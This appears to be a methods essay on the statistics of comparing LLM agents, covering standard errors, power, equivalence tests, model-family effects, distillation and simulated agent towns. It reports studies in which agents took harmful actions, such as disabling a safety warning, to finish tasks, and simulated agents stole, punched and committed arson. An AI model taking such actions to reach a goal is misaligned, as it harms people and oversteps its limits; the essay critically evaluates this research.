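The standard error of a gap is the typical size of the error that chance introduces. Suppose models A and B each run K trials on each of n tasks. On task i, A would pass a share aᵢ of its trials in the long run, and B would pass a share bᵢ. The observed difference dᵢ is A's pass rate over its K trials minus B's.

The true difference aᵢ − bᵢ varies from task to task, and V is its variance. Luck adds to this. A single trial by A has variance aᵢ(1 − aᵢ), and averaging over K trials divides that by K. If sA and sB are the averages of these within-task variances over all tasks, then

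variance of dᵢ = V + (sA + sB)/K

The measured gap is the average of dᵢ over n tasks, so its variance is n times smaller. Taking the square root gives the standard error:

SE = √([V + (sA + sB)/K] / n)

This is equivalent to Miller's formula. It assumes that the tasks are independent draws from a larger pool of similar tasks, and that A's luck on a task is independent of B's. A researcher can calculate the standard error without knowing V, sA or sB by dividing the standard deviation of the n differences by √n, so the formula is more useful for planning.

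In an invented example, A leads B by 6 points on 100 tasks, with V = 0.04 and sA = sB = 0.12. The value 0.12 is realistic because a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs of 500 tasks implies a within-task variance of 500 × 0.015², or about 0.11. With one trial per task, the standard error is √(0.28/100), or 5.3 points, so the 95% interval (the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) runs from about −4 to 16. With five trials per task, the standard error is 3.0 points and the interval runs from just above 0 to 12. More trials per task can bring the standard error close to √(0.04/100) = 2.0 points but never below it, because they don't reduce V.

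These figures apply only if both models attempt the same tasks. If each model had its own random sample of tasks, one might get an easier set, and the variances of aᵢ and bᵢ would replace V. With a variance of 0.12 for each, the standard error at five trials would be 5.4 points instead of 3.0.

Often, the only published scores are from single runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, finds that with one run per model, the standard error of the gap between two similar models is roughly √(p(1 − p)/n) on most benchmarks, where p is the pass rate and n is the number of tasks. At a pass rate of 80% on 500 tasks, this is 1.8 points, so a lead of less than about 3.5 points could easily be chance.

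If only these particular tasks matter, V drops out and enough trials can make the standard error as small as desired. But other tasks usually matter too, because people mostly use benchmark scores to predict performance on them. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench for publishing intervals that cover only the variation between runs. Such intervals are too narrow for a claim about command-line work in general.

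### When to add trials and when to add tasks

With a fixed number of trials per model, N = nK, the variance of the gap is V/n + (sA + sB)/N. Spreading the trials over more tasks reduces V/n and leaves the second term unchanged. It is therefore better to use more tasks with fewer trials each, as long as there are suitable tasks to add. Mustahsan and colleagues also show this for the score of a single agent.

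The table applies this to the example. The last column gives the *power*, the probability of detecting a true gap of 6 points. A gap counts as detected when the 95% interval lies entirely above zero.

| Tasks | Trials per task | Trials per model | Standard error (points) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.3 | 20% |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 3.0 | 52% |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.5 | 66% |
| 250 | 2 | 500 | 2.5 | 66% |
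| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.4 | 72% |

Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, which requires a standard error of at most the gap divided by 2.8. Solving for the number of tasks gives

n = 7.85 × [V + (sA + sB)/K] / gap²

For a gap of 6 points, or 0.06, a researcher needs 611 tasks with one trial each or 192 tasks with five trials each. With only 100 tasks, the researcher would need 41 trials per task, or 4,100 trials per model.

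Extra trials make sense when a benchmark has no more tasks or when new ones are expensive to write. Wang finds that variation between trials usually contributes more to the standard error than V does, so averaging over a handful of trials can make a test much more sensitive. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one trial per question to ten reduces the smallest gap detectable with 80% power from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Further trials help less once (sA + sB)/K is well below V. At least two trials per task are useful in any case, because a single trial can't separate luck from real differences between tasks.

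Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at their median standard deviation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs per agent and a 1-point improvement takes 36. These figures account only for variation between runs, so they apply only to claims about the same 500 tasks. For claims about similar tasks in general, the smallest gap that 9 runs could detect would be about 3.2 points if V were 0.04.

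Adding more tasks can't make up for testing in too few harnesses. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that, for the leaderboard data they analysed, even infinitely many tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Using a rerun as a yardstick

Rerunning an agent without changing anything shows how much its results vary between runs. Liu and Han count *flips*, tasks that an agent passes in one run and fails in another. On their 45 hard tasks, rerunning the agent flipped a median of 13% of tasks, as did changing the harness, while changing the model flipped 26%. Scores changed less because flips in opposite directions mostly cancel out.

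The variances from the previous formula also determine the flip rate. Two trials by A on the same task disagree with probability 2aᵢ(1 − aᵢ), so a rerun of A flips a share 2sA of the tasks on average. A trial by A and one by B disagree with probability

aᵢ(1 − bᵢ) + bᵢ(1 − aᵢ) = aᵢ(1 − aᵢ) + bᵢ(1 − bᵢ) + (aᵢ − bᵢ)²

Averaged over tasks, the rate at which two models' outcomes differ is the mean flip rate of their reruns plus the mean squared difference between their true pass rates. In Liu and Han's data, the flip rate was about 13 points higher for a change of model than for a rerun, which corresponds to a typical difference of √0.13, or 36 points, between the models' true pass rates on a given task. This figure is rough because the medians come from different pairs of runs. The flip rate for a change of harness was no higher than for a rerun.

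Equal flip rates don't prove that two harnesses are equally good. A harness that raised the pass rate by 5 points on every task would add only 0.05², or a quarter of a point, to the flip rate. The flips are better evidence on whether each harness has particular tasks on which it reliably does better. Liu and Han tested this with two Qwen models and two runs in each harness. When they compared pairs of harnesses, they found 12 cases in which exactly one of the two harnesses passed the task in each run. The same harness passed both times in 5 of them, about what chance would produce. When they compared the two models instead, the same model passed both times in 10 of 15 such cases, though chance could explain that too.

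Flips also limit what a small test can detect. McNemar's test, the standard way to compare two single runs, ignores every task on which the runs agree. On the 45 hard tasks, two runs disagreed on about six. If all six favoured the same run, the p-value would be 0.03, but with a five-to-one split it would be 0.22. Liu and Han calculate that 45 tasks detect a true difference of about 13 points only half the time, and that no difference can be detected with 80% power at this rate of disagreement. With 447 tasks, the smallest difference detectable with 80% power is about 5 points.

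Each model needs its own rerun. Excluding the two Claude Opus models raised the median flip rate for reruns from 13% to 16%, so a rerun of Opus would understate how much the other models vary between runs.

Researchers often report the standard deviation of a few run scores, but Wang recommends calculating the variance of each task's results across the runs and averaging over tasks. In a simulation with 100 tasks and five runs, this estimate had about 500 times less variance than the one based on run scores. It can miss a problem that affects a whole run, such as degraded service from a hosting company. If the run scores vary much more than the task results predict, the researcher should look for such a problem.

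### Related tasks and many comparisons

The standard error formula treats each task as a separate piece of evidence, but benchmarks often contain groups of related tasks. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, has many tasks from the same software project, and a model that knows the project well may do better on all of them. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

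SE = (1/n) × √(sum over groups of [sum of (dᵢ − d̄) within the group]²)

Here d̄ is the average difference over all tasks. If a model does unusually well on every task in a group, the deviations add up and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for this grouping raised the standard error of a model's score from 0.44 to 1.34. In a simulation whose agents influence one another, the whole simulated world may count as a single observation.

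Repeated trials of the same task are also correlated. Mustahsan and colleagues give a formula for the standard error of an agent's score that treats all trials as independent. If an agent passes 60% of its trials, with five trials on each of 100 tasks, the formula gives √(0.24/500), or 2.2 points. If half of the variance is between tasks, the correct figure is √((0.12 + 0.12/5)/100), or 3.8 points. Calculating the standard error from each task's average score avoids this mistake.

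Comparing many models also makes false positives more likely. Ten models form 45 pairs, so if all ten were equally good, testing each pair with a 5% false-positive rate would still report about two differences on average. Holm's method corrects for this by comparing the smallest of the 45 p-values with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. Researchers lose less power if they choose a few important comparisons in advance and correct only for those.

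A correction for multiple comparisons covers only the comparisons included in it, and it can't replace a rerun. The 3.4-point difference between OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent was significant after Holm's correction (p = 0.024) but lost its significance over two runs.

### "No difference found" and "shown to be within 2 points"

A test that finds no significant difference may be too small to detect one. In the invented example with one trial per task, the test would miss a true gap of 6 points 80% of the time. To show that two agents are about equally good, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose a margin, such as 2 points, and then calculate the 90% interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies between −2 and +2, they can conclude that the difference is smaller than 2 points. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against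 a difference below −2 and one against a difference above +2.

In Liu and Han's results on the larger task set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 1.8 points with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with a 90% interval from −4.7 to +1.1. With Claude Opus 5.5, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode differed by 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.7 to +1.2. Both intervals include zero, but only the Opus interval excludes a difference of more than 2 points, while the Qwen interval includes deficits of more than 4.

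A difference can also be distinguishable from zero but small. For example, an interval from 0.4 to 3.2 points excludes both zero and any difference above 5 points.

Showing that two models are equivalent within a narrow margin takes a lot of data. If two models are truly equal, the standard error must be about 0.7 points to give an 80% chance of showing that they are within 2 points of each other. With the variances from the example and five trials per task, that takes about 1,900 tasks, ten times as many as it takes to detect a 6-point gap. Fewer tasks would be needed if the models succeeded and failed on nearly the same ones, because V would be smaller.

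Researchers should fix the margin before they see the interval, since afterwards they can always find a margin that contains it. Liu and Han chose 10 points, then tightened this to 5 after running the larger task set, because 5 points was about the smallest difference that set could detect. The change didn't favour their conclusion, since a tighter margin makes equivalence harder to show. They also published the intervals, so readers can apply their own margin. A buyer who would change models for a 3-point improvement needs an interval that excludes 3 points, even if the researchers only aimed to exclude 5.

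## Telling a difference between families from a difference between models

With enough tasks and reruns, researchers can establish that one model beats another. They often go further and conclude that Claude models are better than GPT models, or that Gemini models break rules more readily. Conclusions about families need a different kind of evidence because models are *nested* in families, meaning that each model belongs to only one family. If a comparison includes one model per developer, all the Claude trials come from the same model, so the data can't show whether other Claude models would do the same.

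Comparing one developer's flagship with another's small model, or a spring release with an autumn one, also mixes differences in tier or release date with the difference between families. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task. In the medical experiment by Wang and colleagues, the five models came from five developers and ranged from 26 to 120 billion parameters, so the 58% of variance associated with the model could reflect the developers, the sizes or the individual models.

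Claims about families often rest on very few models. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in 16 scenarios where an agent could finish its job by doing something harmful, such as disabling a safety warning. The models chose the harmful action in 22% to 98% of trials, and the paper describes differences in how they did so as family traits. But two of its five families had only one model each (Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.3). Within the DeepSeek family, V3.2 tended to work up to the violation in several steps, while R1, a reasoning model, tended to commit it directly. Qwen's reasoning model differed from its standard version in the same way, so reasoning training seems to predict this behaviour better than family does.

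A trait is more convincing as a family trait when it recurs across several of the family's models. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI looked for patterns in benchmark scores that remain after accounting for general ability. The main pattern was doing well on agentic tasks but badly on vision and mathematics. The five models that fitted it best were all Claude models from 2024 and 2025, and the five that fitted it worst were all from OpenAI. But the pattern was only borderline significant, and four of the five Claude models were successive versions of Sonnet. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores from similar models, which could make models in the same family look more alike than they are.

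### A regression with a family term

The equation that Wang and colleagues used for the medical tasks has one term for the model. To study families, researchers can split it into a family term F and a term M for the model within its family. With T for the task and H for the harness, the score of a trial is

y = μ + T + F + M + H + FH + MH + TF + TM + TH + ε

| Term | What it estimates |
|---|---|
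| μ | The average score over all trials |
| T | How much easier or harder a task is than the average task |
| F | How far a family's average lies above or below μ |
| M | How far a model lies above or below its family's average |
| H | How much a harness raises or lowers scores in general |
| FH | How much more a harness helps one family than the others |
| MH | How much more a harness helps one model than the rest of its family |
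| TF, TM, TH | Whether a task particularly suits a family, a model or a harness |
| ε | Chance variation between trials, and any more specific combinations |

For pass-or-fail results, the same terms usually predict the log-odds of passing, and there is no ε. An analyst can add terms for tier and release date if the families overlap on them.

With one model per family, F and M always occur together, so only their sum can be estimated. A model that scores 6 points above average could be 6 points above its family's average in an average family, or 14 points below it in a family that is 20 points above average. The interactions FH and MH can't be separated either, for the same reason.

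Statistical software may not reveal this. If a researcher leaves out M, the regression treats every trial as separate evidence about the family. For two models that each pass about 60% of 1,000 independent trials, the standard error for the family difference would be about 2 points, no matter how much models within a family vary.

### Fixed and random effects

A *fixed* effect gives each named family its own estimate. A *random* effect treats the families as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much that population varies. Regressions that combine the two are called mixed-effects models.

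To find out whether Claude models outperform GPT models, researchers should make family a fixed effect, because the question is about those two families. Models within a family should be a random effect if the conclusion is meant to cover untested models, such as the next release. They can be fixed if the claim is only about a developer's current models and the test includes all of them. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses similar reasoning to treat models as fixed, because researchers usually pick them on purpose and don't want to generalise to a population of models. It treats questions and prompt wordings as random.

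Family should be treated as a random effect when the question is how much the choice of developer matters in general. For instance, *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had models from seven providers score the same texts and treated the providers as a random sample from a wider population. Consistent differences between providers accounted for 33.4% of the variance in scores. The analysis has no separate term for the model, so this share combines the effects of provider and model.

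Four developers are too few for such an estimate. If the averages of four families have a standard deviation of 5 points and family averages follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 2.8 to 18.6 points. The true differences between developers could therefore be small or very large. Having six or seven developers doesn't help much. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) treated six models as a random sample in one of its analyses and warned that the estimated variance between models was very imprecise.

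The interactions are usually better modelled as random effects, because there are so many of them. *DEPART* (2026) compared seven models on about 18 benchmarks in 54 languages, which produced hundreds of pairings. A separate fixed effect for each pairing would have fitted noise. Random effects pull an estimate towards zero when there is little data behind it.

### How many models a family needs

Suppose models within a family differ with a standard deviation of 8 points, and a researcher tests k models from each of two families. The average of k models has a variance of 8²/k, and the difference between two such averages has twice that. Its standard error is

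SE = 8 × √(2/k)

The last column of the table shows the smallest family difference that a test would detect with 80% power, which is 2.8 times the standard error.

| Models per family | Standard error (points) | Smallest detectable difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.3 | 31.7 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 18.3 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 10.0 |
| 28 | 2.1 | 6.0 |

These figures leave out run-to-run noise, which adds little. If each model's measured score has a standard error of 2 points, the standard error with three models per family rises only from 6.5 to 6.7. Extra tasks and reruns can bring it back down to 6.5 but no lower. The table also assumes that the researcher already knows the 8 points. The researcher can't estimate that figure from data with only one model per family.

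No developer sells 28 current models, so researchers need another way to reduce the error. Much of the variation within a family comes from tier, and they can remove that part by comparing like with like. Take two invented families, Maple and Willow, with these scores:

| Tier | Maple | Willow | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 52 | 48 | 4 |
| Middle | 61 | 55 | 6 |
| Flagship | 67 | 65 | 2 |

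Maple leads by 4 points on average. Ignoring tier gives a standard error of 6.6 points and a 95% interval from −14 to 22. Using the three within-tier differences reduces the standard error to 1.2 points and narrows the interval to −1 to 9. The interval is still wide for such a small standard error because three differences give only a rough estimate of how much the lead varies. Matching also relies on the tiers being comparable, and the rules for choosing models in late 2026 often led to different conclusions about which tiers were.

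The models in a family may be less independent than the formula assumes. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), leading developers routinely make smaller models by *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs. A small model may therefore share the quirks of the particular flagship model it was trained on. If the models' deviations from their family's long-run average have a correlation of 0.5, three models carry as much information as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 6.5 to 9.2 points. Testing models from several generations would help, provided the release dates are similar across families.

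### Whether family decides if a multi-agent harness helps

In the GAIA experiment, Starace predicted that the multi-agent planner-actor-rater harness would beat ReAct on the harder questions. It did so clearly for the three Claude models but not for Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5. Starace concluded that a model's family, rather than its tier, determines whether a multi-agent harness helps.

The table shows gains in points over ReAct on the harder questions. The excluded trials are those that ended because of the fault in Anthropic's web-fetching tool. "Plan first" is the harness that starts with a written plan.

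| Model | Planner-actor-rater, failures excluded | Planner-actor-rater, failures counted as wrong | Plan first, failures excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19 | 11 | −7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22 | 10 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28 | 14 | 27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The first column rules out tier as the whole explanation. Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5 were all flagships, yet they gained 28, 6 and 2 points. The column can't show that family is the reason, because Google and OpenAI had one model each. If the family labels were unrelated to the gains, the three Claude models would still have the three largest gains by chance one time in ten. Starace also arrived at the family explanation after seeing the results, though the experiment was preregistered.

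The standard error leads to the same conclusion. The Claude gains average 23.1 points with a standard deviation of 4.4. If Gemini models vary as much as Claude models do, the difference between the Claude average and the single Gemini model has a standard error of 4.4 × √(1/3 + 1), or 5.1 points. Because the 4.4 is estimated from only three models, the 95% interval for the 17-point difference is wide, running from about −5 to 39. For GPT-5.5, the interval runs from about 0 to 43. The data are compatible with large differences between families, but also with no difference between Claude and Gemini.

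The results also depend heavily on how failed trials are counted. The average Claude gain exceeds the average gain of the other two by 19 points if failed trials are excluded and by 8 if they count as wrong. When they count as wrong, Sonnet's 95% interval includes zero, as Gemini's and GPT-5.5's do. Starace's regression, which combines the easier and harder questions, changes even more. With failures counted as wrong, the planner-actor-rater harness multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.5 for both Opus and Gemini (p = 0.98 for the difference). With failures excluded, it multiplied them by 3.3 for Opus, 1.9 for Haiku and 1.5 for Gemini, which puts Haiku closer to Gemini than to Opus.

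A more serious problem is that ReAct had different tools from the other two harnesses. Opus and Sonnet gained nearly as much in the plan-first harness, which has no rater, as in the multi-agent one. For those two models, the likelier causes are the new tools and the planning stage, which both harnesses share. Only Haiku clearly did better with the multi-agent harness than with the plan-first one, by 26 points. Haiku is the smallest of the three models, so this difference looks more like an effect of tier.

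The family pattern disappears in the plan-first harness, where Gemini gained almost as much as Sonnet and Haiku did worse. The search service is another confound. All three Claude models used Anthropic's, so even a gain shared by the whole family could come from the search rather than from the models.

Claude models also had more room to improve, since they scored 31% to 56% in ReAct, compared with 69% for Gemini and 76% for GPT-5.5. This doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the multi-agent harness also removed a larger share of the Claude models' errors (28% to 63%) than of Gemini's (19%) or GPT-5.5's (7%).

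Starace's data therefore support only the narrower claim that the three Claude models gained more than these two rivals when both the harness and the tools changed. Starace suggests testing more models to see whether the advantage depends on the developer. That test would need several models from Google and OpenAI, with the same tools and the same search service in every harness. It would be more persuasive if researchers also predicted the gain for a new Claude model before testing it.

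### Shared errors and distillation between families

Model families may also be less separate than a comparison between them assumes, because developers train on much of the same public text and some may train on one another's outputs. Anthropic alleged in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, three US agencies in September accused six Chinese companies, including the developers of Qwen, Kimi and GLM, of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

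Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Senate that there was strong evidence of such distillation. Chinese commentators dispute how the US side presents it. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who sees the accusations as an attempt to hold back China's progress and notes that distillation is common across the industry. Even if the accusations are correct, we can't tell from the number of exchanges how much of a model's behaviour came from its rival.

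Models from different developers make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Having the same developer raised agreement by only 2 percentage points, while each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. In a second set of 349 models, a shared developer added about 7 points and a shared architecture about 8.

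Models from different developers can also be related. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Other evidence on whether models from the same family make more similar errors is mixed. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, compared 17 models that answer questions about images and found that their accuracy across questions correlated at 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. But some models from the same family were nearly identical. Three were fine-tuned versions of one small Qwen model, and two were a single model with and without a special prompt. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had models estimate unknown quantities. Errors correlated at 0.59 between different models, and pairs from the same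 family were not detectably more alike. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes.

Family seems to have a clearer effect on how models respond to a prompt. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) ranked adjectives by how strongly they affected each model's output when added to a prompt. The rankings were almost unrelated between families but correlated at 0.44 between two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4o mini, though that is only one pair. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) used a classifier to identify 51 models from sequences of whole numbers the models wrote. Given four or five sequences, the classifier still confused some models, but only with others from the same developer. But a recognisable pattern in a model's output does not necessarily affect how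 well the model works.

Shared errors make a comparison between two named families more precise, because tasks that every model fails don't affect the difference between their scores. But they also make it harder to generalise across developers, because they make agreement between families weaker evidence. If N models have errors with an average correlation of r, averaging their answers reduces error only as much as averaging N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent models would. At a correlation of 0.59, 30 models reduce error about as much as 1.7 independent ones.

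If Kimi learned some of its habits from Claude through distillation, a comparison of the two will understate how much their developers' own training differs, and similar behaviour in both would not count as two independent findings. Researchers who suspect such a link can repeat the analysis without one of the families, or treat the two as a single group, and see whether the conclusion changes.

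## Comparing populations of agents in a simulated world

In most of the comparisons so far, each agent worked alone and could not affect another agent's trial. In a simulated society, agents talk, trade and fight with one another, so each becomes part of the others' environment. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five copies of a simulated town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. Four of the towns each used a different model, and the fifth used a mixture of those four. The Claude town had no crimes or deaths, while every agent in the Grok town died within about four days. Angelo (2026) covered the results for Fortune under a headline that called Claude "the safest".

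### Ten roles in five identical towns

Each agent has more than 120 tools for actions such as moving, talking, publishing and voting. Every town has the same ten roles, including a scientist, a resource strategist and a conflict mediator. An agent loses energy constantly and dies if it runs out. Recharging costs credits, which agents earn mainly by winning one another's votes for grants. Any agent can propose a law, which passes if 70% of the agents support it.

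The crime count covers punches, thefts of credits and arson, each of which has its own tool. The prompt and the tool descriptions call these acts criminal or illegal, but no automatic punishment follows. The prompt also gives agents a reason to punch by listing it, along with hugging and flirting, as a way to restore "influence", one of four needs that every agent has to keep up. It also tells the mediator, an agent named Anchor, to manufacture conflict, including through "physical confrontations". The count therefore partly measures how a model resolves contradictory instructions.

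In the table, the crime totals come from the developer's announcement, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Moderate number of votes, 55–85% in favour |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Most votes of the five, around 55% in favour |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (dead in about 4 days) | 183 | Few proposals |
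| GPT-5-mini | 0 (dead within 7 days) | 2 | None |

The 98% may overstate how much the Claude agents agreed. A proposal passed as soon as six agents besides its proposer had voted for it, so up to three agents never had to vote. Proposals received 5.7 votes on average, which fits this pattern. The voters were also copies of one model in different roles, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a law was sensible than agreement among ten independent voters would be.

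Akkil and colleagues used cheaper models to save money, so their results don't describe any developer's flagship. Sonnet was in the middle of Anthropic's range, while the Flash, Fast and mini models were light versions, though the researchers consider all four matched on cost tier. The Grok town used a version of Grok that doesn't reason before it acts. The prompt also told every agent which model powered it, so an agent could have acted on what it had learned in training about Claude or Grok. Rerunning the towns without that line, or with the names swapped, would test this.

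### One town counts as one observation

Agents in the same town don't act independently, so the forty agents in four single-model towns can't be treated as forty independent observations. On the first day in the Grok town, an agent called Blackbox punched Anchor, and Anchor immediately punched back. About an hour later a third agent, Flora, threatened Anchor and stole its credits. By the end of the day, five agents had committed offences. If Blackbox had not thrown the first punch, some of the later offences might not have happened.

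A simple model shows how much retaliation can add. If every crime provokes r further crimes on average, then s unprovoked crimes grow to

s + sr + sr² + … = s / (1 − r)

The total is 5 times s when r is 0.8 and 10 times s when r is 0.9. A model that is slightly more likely to retaliate would therefore produce twice as many crimes. Retaliation also magnifies the effect of luck, because the total can depend heavily on whether a feud happens to start in the first few hours.

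For a comparison of models, the unit of observation is therefore the town. Suppose a researcher runs R towns of m agents for each of two models. Let σ_A be the standard deviation of crimes among agents in the same town, and σ_W the standard deviation that chance adds between towns with the same model. The standard error of the difference in crimes per agent is then

SE = √(2(σ_W² + σ_A²/m) / R)

With σ_W = 4 and σ_A = 6, one town of ten agents per model gives a standard error of 6.3 crimes per agent. Increasing each town to a thousand agents would reduce it only to 5.7, while running five towns of ten agents per model would reduce it to 2.8. With one town per model, the researcher can't estimate σ_W. Similarly, a researcher who tests only one model per family can't estimate how much models within the family vary.

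Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration "several times". They report that the numbers varied but each town's overall behaviour was consistent, and they publish figures from one representative run. How strongly this consistency supports a difference between models depends on the number of runs. If the model made no difference, a single Grok town would have more crimes than a single Claude town half the time. With three towns per model, the chance that every Grok town would have more crimes than every Claude town is 1 in 20. Repeated runs are also more likely to match on broad labels such as "collapse", which Akkil and colleagues assigned themselves, than on crime counts.

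In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) measured how much outcomes can vary between identical towns. The original software isn't public, so they rebuilt the town from the released prompts, role profiles and logs, and ran it with a newer Grok model. Three towns with the same rules had 33, 4 and 0 crimes after three days. In a second study, they ran five towns under each of two sets of rules, which differed mainly in how reliably a victim or witness could prove a crime. Each row in the table shows a pair of towns with the same random seed.

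| Pair | Crimes with less reliable proof | Crimes with certain proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 123 |
| 2 | 68 | 89 |
| 3 | 46 | 13 |
| 4 | 67 | 33 |
| 5 | 65 | 2 |
| Total | 267 | 260 |

The totals are almost equal, but a researcher who had run only the first pair would have found six times as many crimes with certain proof as with less reliable proof. Running only the fifth pair would have shown the opposite, with over thirty times as many crimes when proof was less reliable. The rebuilt town had 39 tools, lasted three days and ran on a faster clock, so results in the original towns may vary more or less than they did in the rebuilt one.

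The repeats broadly confirmed the gap between Claude and Gemini, 0 crimes against 683, and a gap that large probably does reflect a difference between the models in this town. Akkil and colleagues go further when they define the crime count, writing that a high count under identical rules points to the model rather than the environment. Their limitations section, however, describes the findings as illustrations and makes no causal claims about the models. This more cautious reading is the better guide, especially for smaller differences such as the one between Gemini and Grok.

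### Crimes per day and per action

Gemini's total of 683 crimes is almost four times Grok's 183, but the Gemini agents lived for the full 15 days and the Grok agents for about four. Both groups therefore committed about 46 crimes a day. Grok's rate is approximate because its log covers six calendar dates, and the first and last may be incomplete. If the Grok agents lived for five days, their rate was about 37 a day.

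Other denominators give different rankings. Offenses made up 5.3% of the Gemini agents' actions and 4.6% of the Grok agents'. Per living agent, Grok's rate was probably higher, because its population shrank while Gemini's stayed at ten.

The Grok town also had more crime than the Gemini town when both are compared over the same period. Akkil and colleagues had another model label every action in the logs, and over the first five dates it flagged 399 violations in the Grok town and 167 in the Gemini town. These labels include attempts and mere mentions of crimes. If the overcount was constant over time, scaling each town's labels to match its final crime total gives about 176 crimes for Grok and 112 for Gemini over those dates. So although the two towns had equal daily averages, Grok's crimes came early, while Gemini's town grew more violent later.

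GPT-5-mini's two crimes are an even clearer case of a low total that is hardly evidence of restraint, because its agents did little and died early. According to Emergence AI, they died because they failed to do what they needed to survive. Only 24% of the town's buildings had visits from at least three agents, compared with 88% in the Claude town, and the agents published 12 posts, compared with 249 in the Claude town. Their crime rate per action was 0.4%, which is low but above Claude's rate of zero.

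Hyland-Wood and colleagues examined the released logs and concluded that lack of energy, rather than violence, seems to have caused the deaths in the original towns, including those of the Grok agents. Of the first three towns they rebuilt, the one with 33 crimes had seven survivors, while the two with 4 and 0 crimes had only two or three each. Some agents starved even though they still had credits to recharge with. Survival in these towns depends partly on remembering to recharge, which has more to do with competence than with peacefulness.

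A comparison of crime in two towns should report the number of agents alive on each day, the number of actions they took, and the number of crimes committed during a period when both towns still had agents. No single rate is enough, because a model that acts more often can have a low crime rate per action and still commit more crimes per day.

### Whether agents behave differently in mixed company

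Akkil and colleagues also compared each model's behaviour in the mixed town with its behaviour in its own town. The table shows the percentage of actions that were violations.

| Model | Single-model town | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.04 |

They call this pattern *normative drift*, meaning that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. On this view, peaceful neighbours restrained the Grok agents, and violent ones led a Claude agent to break the rules. That would matter for safety testing, because a model that behaves well when tested on its own might not do so among other developers' models.

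Grok's rate fell sharply in the mixed town, but its roles changed as well as the agents around it. The 4.6% is an average over all ten roles, while in the mixed town Grok played only the scientist, the engineer and the intelligence specialist. Gemini played Anchor, the mediator instructed to provoke conflict.

In the second study by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, a Grok-driven Anchor committed 152 of the 191 crimes in the five towns without law enforcement. The other nine agents averaged about 4 crimes each over the five towns, compared with 19 for all ten. Grok's average would therefore have been about three-quarters lower if it had not driven Anchor, even if no agent had influenced another. Violence was less concentrated in the original Grok town, where the risk researcher, Kade, had a rate of 3.6%, so roles may explain less of the fall there.

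The released logs would allow a fairer comparison of how often the scientist, engineer and intelligence specialist offended in the Grok-only town and in the mixed town. Any remaining difference would be better evidence that an agent's company affects its behavior, though it would still come from one town of each kind. Researchers should also check that both towns used the same model, because the mixed town's configuration list omits the "non-reasoning" suffix from Grok's name, though this may just be an abbreviation.

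The smaller drop in Gemini's rate is even less certain. Emergence AI reports 352 crimes in the mixed town, but the table used to calculate these rates includes only 237. If the missing crimes were spread evenly over the agents, Gemini's rate would be 6.2%, higher than in its own town.

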